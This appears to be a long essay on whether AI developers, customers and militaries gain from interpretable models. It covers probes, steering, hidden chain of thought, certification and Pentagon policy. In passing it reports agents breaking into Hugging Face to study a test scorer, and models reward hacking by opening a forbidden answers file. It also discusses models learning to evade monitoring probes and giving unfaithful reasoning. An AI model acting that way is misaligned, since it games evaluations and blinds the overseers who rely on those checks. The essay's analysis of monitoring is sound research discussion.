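In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler tool, the probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. Ferreira and colleagues used one to detect the effect of hints. A company can use a probe to decide which requests to block without anyone understanding the model's concepts, but only if the company already knows what to look for.

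### Reasoning text after an incident

An AI agent's chain of thought can show why something went wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, their motive was unclear from the record of their actions. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

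The right fix depends on the motive for the attack. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have protected the answers better or kept them out of reach. If the agents were trying to work out how the scorer judged them, protecting the answers would leave the reason for the attack in place. OpenAI would also need to examine how training had made the score so important.

In a smaller example from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, researchers rewarded a reasoning model for insecure code, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. People could read this without a sparse autoencoder, and it pointed to the same kind of cause as the internal features.

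But the text doesn't always contain the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also studied reasoning models and found many behaviours that were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought, including some where the stated reasoning was unfaithful. The text will also be less useful to investigators if models gain more control over what they write, as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Who gains, and how often to look

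Finding a fault is worth money to a developer only if the developer would otherwise have paid for it. Let $p$ be the chance that a new model has a serious fault that ordinary tests miss, $q$ the chance that an inspection finds it, $L$ the loss the developer would avoid, and $C$ the cost of the inspection. The expected gain is

$$V = pqL - C.$$

With invented numbers, if $p$ is 10%, $q$ is 30%, $L$ is $5 million and $C$ is $100,000, the developer gains $50,000 by inspecting. If customers or the public bear 60% of the loss, $L$ falls to $2 million and the developer loses $40,000 by inspecting, even though society as a whole would still gain.

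A company that trains and uses its own defect detector would keep most of the benefit of fixing the model's faults, because it pays for the missed defects. The developer of a general model like CLIP would keep less, because the companies that build on the model and their customers suffer most of the losses. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the general model, since otherwise each of those companies has to repeat the work. They also note that a fault can persist after people know about it, because retraining is expensive and new versions take time.

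The benefits of inspecting models don't show that designing them to be legible is worthwhile. Apart from the one-line defect detector, the models in these cases were ordinary networks or classifiers that nobody had designed to be read. Researchers inspected them after training and got the benefits without the disadvantages that a legible design would bring with every use. Amodei hopes for a similar kind of inspection, like a medical scan, that developers would repeat after correcting a model. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

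Suppose the developer in the example could double $q$ to 60% with a legible design that costs an extra $1 million to run. The better inspections would be worth only another $150,000, so the developer would do better to use an opaque model and inspect it occasionally. A legible design would pay only if faults were much more common or expensive, or if inspections of opaque models found hardly anything.

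The chain of thought is the main exception. An investigator who wants to know why an agent attacked a company needs the agent's reasoning from that run. If the agent had reasoned in vectors, its developer might be able to recover them by replaying the run, but would still have to translate them, and current tools rarely identify what caused a behaviour. To have readable text after an incident, a developer must keep the model reasoning in text all the time and accept any resulting loss of capability, including on the many runs where nothing goes wrong.

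## Steering, inspection and what customers pay for

A developer who can read a model's concepts may also be able to change them. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations while it runs. It should be among the easiest benefits of legibility to sell, because customers would see the difference in the output. But it has to compete with telling the model in words what to do, which costs very little.

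### How steering works

To steer a language model towards baseball, a researcher can run 72 texts about baseball and 72 about other subjects through it and record the vectors at one layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for baseball:

$$w = \text{mean}(h^{+}) - \text{mean}(h^{-}).$$

When the model answers a new question, the software adds some of this direction to each vector at that layer:

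$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $w$ is $(1, 0)$ and a vector is $(3, 1)$, steering with $\alpha = 4$ turns the vector into $(7, 1)$. To remove the concept, the software subtracts the part of the vector that lies along $w$, which leaves $(0, 1)$. The model's weights don't change, so the operator can turn the steering off for the next question.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled texts. In May 2024, Anthropic used one to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic turned the feature up and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model advised a user with $10 to spend it on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer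 Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

The demonstration showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, which is much better evidence than a plausible label. But Anthropic called the change precise and surgical, and the answers don't really support that, since someone who wants advice about $10 gets a worse answer from this model. A useful test of steering therefore has to measure the damage as well as the intended change.

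### Prompts are hard to beat

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran such a test on 500 concepts and two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), whether it addressed the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

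or zero if any of the three was zero. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question scores 0. If it partly addresses the question, it scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

The same study measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
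|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models much better than the steering methods did. Its lead came mostly from the larger model, where it scored about 1.07, while the best steering method did no better there than on the smaller one. This weakens the commercial case for steering, since customers mostly use models far larger than either. Increasing the steering strength also made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction.

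The prompting result seems solid. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on the larger model and got 1.079, using prompts that averaged 93 tokens. The result for sparse autoencoders is less solid, because the concepts came from automatic labels that were often shallow or wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by comparing when they were active with the tags people had put on online forum posts, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then steered about as well for several of the forums as LoRA had in *AxBench*. However, the procedure kept only the 50 best matches, so the result doesn't show that a developer could steer any concept a customer asked for. Prompting also improved with the clearer labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, and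 consider it more useful for research than in products.

Newer steering methods score higher than prompting on *AxBench*'s own metric. One, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), imitates what a prompt does inside the model and varies the steering strength from token to token. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including this one, and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. In one comparison on the smaller Gemma model, the imitation method raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

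That conclusion depends partly on Yang and colleagues' decision to give eleven side effects equal weight. A company that makes a children's storytelling toy might not care if its model gets worse at algebra. When the researchers trained the methods in English and then gave instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept usually still appeared in the answers, but most methods damaged the answers more than in English. A customer who tested steering only in English would miss this additional damage.

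### What a prompt can't do

Guide Labs, the start-up behind Steerling-8B, sells steering as a feature. In June 2026 it gave invited users access to Clarity, a chat service with a button for turning the model's concepts up or down. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) admit that rewording the prompt can often do the same job as turning a concept up. They think turning a concept down is more reliable than prompting, because the model can then avoid an output even if the user's prompt pushes towards it. In their example, the model described a computer scientist as a man, but its description became gender-neutral when they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". They suggest this makes the chatbot more trustworthy for hiring. One description of an imaginary person is very little evidence for that, and a model can write gender-neutral prose while still ranking men higher.

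The idea behind it is sound, however. A prompt is text, so other text can contradict it, and the model may follow that text instead. An operator who intervenes inside the model doesn't have to rely on the model following a prompt. *AxBench* cites one case in which sparse autoencoders gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions (compact search patterns) in its code. Yang and colleagues mention another advantage, that an operator can set steering to any strength, which a prompt doesn't allow.

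Internal access is more clearly useful for monitoring. The table shows that the linear probe, the worst method for steering, was among the best at detecting concepts. It also takes very little computation. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, a probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A model with 100 billion parameters already does about 200 billion, so the probe adds less than a ten-millionth to the total. Running a second language model with 10 billion parameters on all of the first model's output would add about 10%. A company that handles billions of requests might not be able to afford the second model on all of them, but it can run the probe on every one.

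Probes also have competitors that need little compute. In *AxBench*, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, not far behind the probe, though the texts were synthetic and their wording often revealed the concept. Fastino Labs (2026) released a guard model with 300 million parameters, which by the same arithmetic would add 0.3%, and claims that it matches guard models up to 90 times larger. It reads only the text, so a customer can run it on the output of any vendor's model, whereas a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers. The probe should have the advantage when the text contains no clues, as when an agent cheats on a test without mentioning it.

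Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) claims to have found an internal signal for this kind of cheating. In November, the company used probes during training. It gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers they were not supposed to open, and under ordinary training they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire's method penalises the model when a probe detects cheating, which the company says sharply reduces cheating. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, notes that the models were about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. The penalty could also teach a model to evade the probe while it continues to cheat. A developer who used the method would want other probes, kept out of training, to check whether the cheating had stopped or had only become harder to detect. Booth also reports that Anthropic already uses probes as guardrails,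 which carries less of this risk because the model isn't trained against them.

### Who pays interpretability companies

Investors believe there is a market. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised $150 million more and announced a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its current product, Silico, has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Guide Labs is much smaller, with $9 million in seed funding.

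These sums show what investors expect, not what customers pay. The named users are more informative, and most of them build models. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on its DNA model Evo 2, and its co-founder told SVDaily that they had extracted new biological concepts. The biologists wanted to learn what the model had learned, so legibility was itself the product. Ai2, which publishes open language models, described in September 2026 how Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested repairs. Both accounts come from Goodfire's partners, and neither independently compares its tools with cheaper methods. The comparisons in *AuditBench* were less favourable to internal tools.

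The strongest sign of demand comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating incidents caused by its own models, one of its senior managers suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation. *The Information* reported this, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The talks failed, partly because Goodfire's management thought it could earn more by selling to several developers. In November, Goodfire instead became one of OpenAI's four outside assessors and agreed to send researchers to look for unexpected behaviour during training.

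The price was only suggested, and it would also have bought the staff and kept the technology from rivals. Still, OpenAI seems to have badly wanted better inspection after it lost control of some agents. This fits the earlier calculation, in which inspection is worth its cost when the developer bears the loss. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted a more legible design, because Goodfire's tools work on ordinary models.

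Guide Labs, which sells a model built for legibility, is the better test of that, but its launch post for Clarity names no customers. In Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, the company also claims to have disproved the belief that large interpretable models must perform worse, which is hard to reconcile with its own 90% estimate for Steerling-8B.

The burden of making models readable might fall for everyone if Goodfire's Nick Cammarata is right. In October 2026 he argued that neural networks look opaque mostly because of bad tools. He estimated that about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning; in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers can partly explain each neuron. GPT-2 XL is also a tiny model by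 2026 standards.

### What buyers ask for and what they buy

In McKinsey's 2024 survey on the state of AI, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. The gap suggests that the concern is often too weak to act on, but it could also reflect a lack of useful products, since there was almost nothing worth buying in 2024. When Goodfire launched, it cited a separate McKinsey finding that 44% of business leaders had experienced at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. This shows a demand for models that behave as intended, which a customer can try to meet with a better model, more testing or a human reviewer, without asking about the model's internals.

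Vendors' advertising gives some idea of what they think wins contracts. In November 2026, Baseten, which runs open models for other companies, announced an offer through Microsoft's Foundry platform. It promises speed, lower cost, control over where data are processed, no storage of prompts or answers, and a service guarantee for customers who pay for reserved capacity. The announcement doesn't mention interpretability, although the models have open weights, which would make them among the easiest to inspect. Baseten is worth $13 billion, about ten times as much as Goodfire was in February. Newcomer's *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status* describes a risk that customers will switch to whichever of these companies is cheapest that day.

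This evidence covers only one kind of supplier, and a press release describes what a supplier offers rather than why customers bought it. A hospital or a bank may want different things. Most contracts are private, so outsiders can't compare the prices of two similar systems that differ only in legibility, which would settle whether customers pay for it.

Many of the features buyers ask for are substitutes for legibility. The bank with the loan model can log every decision, so that after a fault it can find the affected applicants and correct their decisions. It can also run its own evaluations on last year's loans. If an assistant cites the bank's lending policy, an employee can check the cited paragraph, although the citation doesn't prove that the model relied on it. All of these are useful even when the model is completely opaque, and the bank can check for itself that they work.

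An indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses, goes further. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to protect certain business customers from copyright claims over the output of their AI. Such a promise gives the customer less reason to care how the model works and the vendor more, because the vendor now bears losses that used to fall on someone else. A broad indemnity for wrong decisions could therefore make developers want legible models, even if no customer asked to inspect the model's internal features. But the copyright promises are much narrower, and a vendor could also respond by raising prices or excluding risky uses.

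### Why vendors hide the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Customers still paid for the hidden tokens. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons, and an experiment in January 2025 showed how much a rival could gain from a small amount of well-chosen reasoning text. Academic researchers took an open model that was already good at maths and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning text from one of Google's Gemini models. After less than half an hour of training on 16 chips, the model beat an early version of o1 on competition maths.

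Competition has pushed developers both to show their models' reasoning and to hide it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed users the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks OpenAI was showing more detailed summaries. That May, Google replaced the raw reasoning in Gemini with summaries, and developers complained that they could no longer find out why their applications were failing. Some customers value the text, but evidently not enough to make hiding it unprofitable.

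OpenAI conceals the reasoning text from customers, in the sense used for the loan model, but its own staff and monitors can still read it. A customer who buys the model has accepted only that they won't see the text themselves. If the developer couldn't read it either, it might ship more faults and lose customers, so the market may still need legible reasoning.

Hiding the chain of thought from users may even help the developer. OpenAI tries not to train the chain of thought to look good, so it can't comfortably show users the unfiltered text. A vendor that had to show everything would be tempted to train the reasoning to look presentable, and that training would make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

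Customers who see only summaries of a model's reasoning have to trust that the vendor's summaries are accurate, even though a summary can leave out the step that mattered. If a developer moved some of the reasoning from text into vectors, these customers would have trouble noticing.

### Paying for a claim nobody can check

A buyer who values legibility may still refuse to pay for it. The economist George Akerlof explained the general problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then withdraw from the market, and the average quality falls.

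Suppose a bank would pay an extra $30,000 a year for a loan model that its vendor can really read, and that keeping the model legible costs the vendor $12,000. Other vendors attach a program that produces plausible explanations at almost no cost. If a share $q$ of the vendors who claim legibility are telling the truth, and $v$ is what true legibility is worth to the bank, it should pay at most

$$qv$$

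extra. With half the claims true, that is $15,000. The honest vendor makes $3,000 and the pretender makes $15,000, so more vendors will pretend. Once the share of true claims falls below 40%, the bank's offer no longer covers the honest vendor's costs, and legible models disappear from a market where every buyer wanted one.

A demonstration wouldn't solve the loan officer's problem. The BERT experiment showed that a convincing description is easy to produce by accident, and producing one on purpose is even easier. Steering is somewhat harder to fake, because the customer can watch the output change. But a vendor could make the steering button secretly add a prompt instead, and judging by *AxBench*, that would probably work better than steering.

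Certification could make honesty more profitable than pretending. Suppose a certifier charges $2,000 for a test that legible models pass 90% of the time and pretenders' models pass 20% of the time, and that buyers ignore claims without a certificate. If half the applicants are honest, about 82% of the certified ones are, and the bank will pay about $24,500. After costs, an honest vendor can expect to make about $8,100 and a pretender about $2,900. A weak certificate, however, is nearly as bad as none. If pretenders pass 80% of the time, the price falls to about $15,900, and an honest vendor can expect to make about $300 and a pretender $10,700.

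A strong test would have to measure what the vendor can do. The certifier could plant faults in copies of the loan model and see how many the vendor finds and how long it takes. It could also ask the vendor to predict how 1,000 applicants' scores will change if feature 4127 is set to its average value, then make the change and count the errors. A vendor that was only good at giving explanations would fail both. The certifier would need to repeat the test for each new version, since retraining may change the features.

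Such tests require access to the weights, and OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors suggest that developers will grant it on some terms. However, according to IT之家, the results of Goodfire's work go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. That may well make the models safer, but a bank choosing between OpenAI and a rival can't see the findings. Buyers can rely on a certificate only if the results are public and comparable, and if the certifier doesn't lose business by failing a client.

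## Military speed against the demand for traceable decisions

Armed forces, unlike banks, may be destroyed by an opponent who decides faster or predicts better, which gives them a reason to accept opaque AI. But they have also promised that the people responsible for their AI will understand how it works. The United States has published a lot about both aims, so most of the evidence below is American.

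### Thirty seconds to decide

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 1 km/s, and the ship's radar detects it 30 km away. The crew has

$$\frac{30\ \text{km}}{1\ \text{km/s}} = 30\ \text{s}$$

before it hits. Most of that time isn't available for thinking. If the ship's interceptor also flies at 1 km/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km out, it must leave within 20 seconds. If the radar needs 6 seconds to confirm the track, 14 remain. An officer who takes 10 seconds to approve each shot can stop one missile, but if two arrive together, the second gets through.

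The Phalanx gun, which entered service with the US Navy in 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile without human approval. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that at least 30 countries had automatic defences supervised by people.

Scharre's larger worry is escalation. Each side may give its machines more freedom because it fears the other will, until the machines react to each other faster than anyone can intervene. He compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% and back up within the hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a battle between two countries' drones.

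The need for speed is a good explanation of why armies automate, but it doesn't explain why they would choose systems that nobody can read. Phalanx works largely by rules that engineers wrote, such as checks on an object's speed and direction. The pace of an engagement leaves no time to read a system during the fighting, but it doesn't stop engineers from reading it during design, testers from reading it before it enters service, or investigators from replaying its records afterwards.

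A readable design might compute more slowly, but the delay would have to be large to matter. If a readable classifier took 0.05 seconds and an opaque one 0.02, the missile would travel another 30 metres in the extra time. Accuracy is a much better reason to accept opacity. If the opaque system let through 5% of missiles and the readable one 10%, an attack with 20 missiles would land one hit on average against the opaque system and two against the readable one, and few captains would choose the readable system. These figures are invented, and an army would have to measure the real gap for each weapon.

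Speed threatens legibility when armies have to update their software so often that they may not have time to read a system before it enters service. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that drone pilots depend on, so developers have written software that guides a drone over the last stretch without a pilot. The other side then adapts in turn. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, concluded from this that armed forces need a system that maximises their ability to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. An analyst who needs three months to understand one feature, as in the loan example, is of little help if a new model arrives every two months.

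### What "traceable" requires

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The traceability principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also mentions transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

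A developer could probably meet the demand for traceable decisions with an opaque network. The developer could record where the training data came from, how it trained and tested the network, and under what conditions the network fails, and then teach this to the officers in charge. The officers would understand a lot about the system without being able to read any of its concepts.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, whose current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it has to stop or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve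 most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before they enter service.

The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The version it replaced, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), did not include this in its design requirements and called only for the operator's interface to give traceable feedback on the system's status. Scharre (2023) connects the addition to deep learning, whose networks are often hard to explain.

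Whether this requires readable internals is debatable. An engineer who can say what data a network learned from and when it fails can explain the technology in one sense, even if she can't say why it classified a particular truck as a tank. The directive also calls only for "appropriate" technologies of this kind, in proportion to the harm a mistake could do. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the principles as meaning that military AI shouldn't be a black box that produces biased or false results. That goes further than the wording, which includes no test of whether anyone can read a network's representations.

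The directive exempts systems like the ship's missile defence from needing the senior officials' approval. The exemption covers systems that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles. These systems must still meet the testing and explainability requirements. The Pentagon thus accepts that nobody can deliberate during such an attack, but it still requires people to understand the system beforehand.

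The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since added a requirement to notify it of waivers. AGORA reproduces this requirement in *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to software that isn't part of a weapon system, so it probably excludes many planning tools.

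The allies' texts are similar. NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability", under which AI should be appropriately understandable, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American wording on responsibility with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement". In a paper for UN talks in 2021, China also called for human control over such weapons. Such statements leave armies a lot of discretion, and diplomats' promises are weak evidence of what an army will buy.

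### The 2026 revision

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for modest changes to the directive's definitions. No replacement appears to have become public by early December.

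The memorandum suggests what a new version might emphasise. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't mention traceability or explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary, which is close to monitorability and doesn't require legibility.

Steerability is closer to legibility, because the memorandum defines it as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. A vendor that can read and alter a model's representations could claim to offer this. But a prompt also changes what happens inside a model. A vendor can therefore meet the requirement with an opaque model that follows instructions, unless the Pentagon defines the term more narrowly.

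The memorandum does tell agencies to give priority to research on these four qualities, so interpretability researchers may get some funding from it.

### DARPA's attempt to build explanations

The Pentagon has also funded research to make AI explainable. From 2017 to 2021 its research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Explainable AI. It asked university and company teams for models that were easier to explain without performing much worse, and for explanations that would help people understand the systems, manage them and trust them when trust was warranted. Some teams worked on tools for analysts who sort through images and other data, and others worked on autonomous machines.

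DARPA's call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate methods were the least explainable. The chart illustrated this supposed trade-off but was not based on measurements. Cynthia Rudin, who advocates building models that people can read, later objected that its axes had no real scale.

The programme's user studies are its most useful result for armies. David Gunning, who had started the programme, and his colleagues reported in a 2021 review that people preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong.

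These findings support making explanations available to analysts and investigators, who have time to use them. They give little support for showing one to the ship's officer, who has 14 seconds and may do worse if he spends them reading. The preference for explanations is also weak evidence that anyone understood the models, because several teams used after-the-fact explanations such as heatmaps, which can be convincing but wrong.

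DARPA's programme mainly left behind a public software toolkit containing the teams' methods. A programme that builds research prototypes can't force the armed forces to buy anything, and a toolkit is much weaker evidence of adoption than a weapons contract that requires its use. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single method of explanation works for every user and task.

### What the Pentagon now rewards

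In his AI strategy for the Pentagon of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's digital and AI office must be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and the strategy makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It gives the same status to benchmarks of a model's objectivity but does not include legibility as a criterion.

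The strategy also lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials should remove blockers, and a new board can waive requirements not set by statute. One project is supposed to produce "interpretable results", a phrase that refers to efforts to deter opponents rather than to reading a model. The AI office had 30 days to define measures of how quickly its main projects deploy AI, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

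Only one requirement in the strategy resembles a demand for legible design. Programme managers must insist on documented interfaces between components, so that another company can replace a part without the original contractor's help. Such interfaces could preserve readable steps like those between the perception and planning software of a self-driving car. But the requirement is meant to make replacing components faster, and it allows each component to remain opaque.

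*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article syndicated by NDTV, describes a later step in the same direction, an unpublished April revision of targeting doctrine. The revision anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

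On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while others complete the paperwork. The services can't repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Much of this is sensible, since two services gain little by checking the same jammer twice, but the limit on repeat reviews becomes dangerous if nobody notices that an update has changed how a learned model behaves.

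Two days later, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the project will prototype a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The command is due by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have since set near-term deadlines for preparing it.

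The best evidence on whether programmes follow the older principles comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. For a report published on 14 October, it surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February.

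Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to establish a reliable rate, and an official who says that requirements conflict with the tenets might be referring to oversight or cooperation with allies. Still, the guidelines have clearly had less staff and authority behind them than the deadlines for speed.

Some members of Congress want more oversight of military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the duty of human judgement into law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. These provisions concern tests, incidents and responsibility, so even the Pentagon's critics in the Senate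 aren't mainly asking for readable models.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over how the military could use the company's technology. Amodei said it wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force, while the Pentagon wanted contracts that allow any lawful use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the June memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A company therefore risks losing its contract if it restricts a model's use, but not merely because its engineers can't read the model.

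The Pentagon is putting speed ahead of documentation, review and perhaps testing. This looks more like neglect than a preference for opaque systems. The Pentagon rewards new models and measures how fast they arrive, and it gets opacity as a side effect. It hasn't published a contest in which an opaque system beat a legible one, which would be evidence of a preference.

### Whether testing is enough

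Armies have their own reasons to want legible systems, and an obvious one is that enemies may try to deceive those systems. If a classifier recognises military trucks by a shortcut, such as the shadow of a particular antenna, the enemy can remove the antenna from real trucks and put it on decoys. The directive requires weapons to resist spoofing, but testing alone may be enough to ensure this. Testers can spend months trying to fool the classifier, and engineers can retrain it on the tricks that work.

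Ordinary test statistics don't settle this, however, because they are reliable only if the cases a system meets in use resemble the test cases. An enemy looks for a rare trick that fools the classifier and then uses it on every truck. If engineers could see that the classifier depended on the antenna, they would know what to test first. Reading a system's internals and testing it therefore work best together, although in experiments with language models, tools for reading internals have often added little to what researchers could learn by questioning the model well.

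Scarce data are a stronger reason for legibility. Suppose an army has 40 photographs of an enemy's new missile launcher, all taken by one satellite around noon. A network could learn to recognise the satellite's image quality, just as the X-ray networks learned which hospital a picture came from. Testing the network on ten held-back photographs wouldn't reveal this, because they have the same quality. The army has no launcher of its own to photograph, and simulated pictures may leave out whatever makes the real one hard to recognise. An engineer inspecting the network's internal concepts might find that it ignored the launcher, which none of the available tests could show.

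Command responsibility is a weaker argument for legible AI than it first appears. The June memorandum keeps commanders accountable for lawful use. A commentary from Fudan University reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees this as continuous with the Biden administration's approach. But commanders have never had to read the code in a guided missile. They need to know what it was built to hit, how often it misses and when not to use it, and they can learn that from good testing. Legibility matters more after an unlawful strike, when investigators have to decide whether the commander, the operator or the developer was at fault. They could answer part of that question from logs of the sensor data and the orders, but the logs wouldn't show why a network mistook a bus for a launcher.

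Operators can trust a system too much. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust its software. Engineers had written that software and could read it, but this did not protect the aircraft. The crews needed to know when the software was likely to be wrong, and realistic exercises that include its known mistakes might teach them this better than a readable network would.

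However, an army that relies on testing must actually carry it out. The GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies, especially those for major weapons programmes, did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The 30-day target adds to the problem for commercial models. If a thorough test takes six weeks, a model that meets the target goes into service at least 12 days before the test is finished.

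## What AI law requires: documents, tests or readable internals

A law that required legibility could keep it from putting a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because rivals would have to make their systems legible too. Legislators use "transparent" and "explainable" for several different duties, so a law that uses these words may not require legibility.

Suppose an employer buys a neural network that ranks job applicants. A law could impose duties at four levels:

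- **Documentation.** The vendor writes down how it trained the network, what the network is for and where it performs badly.
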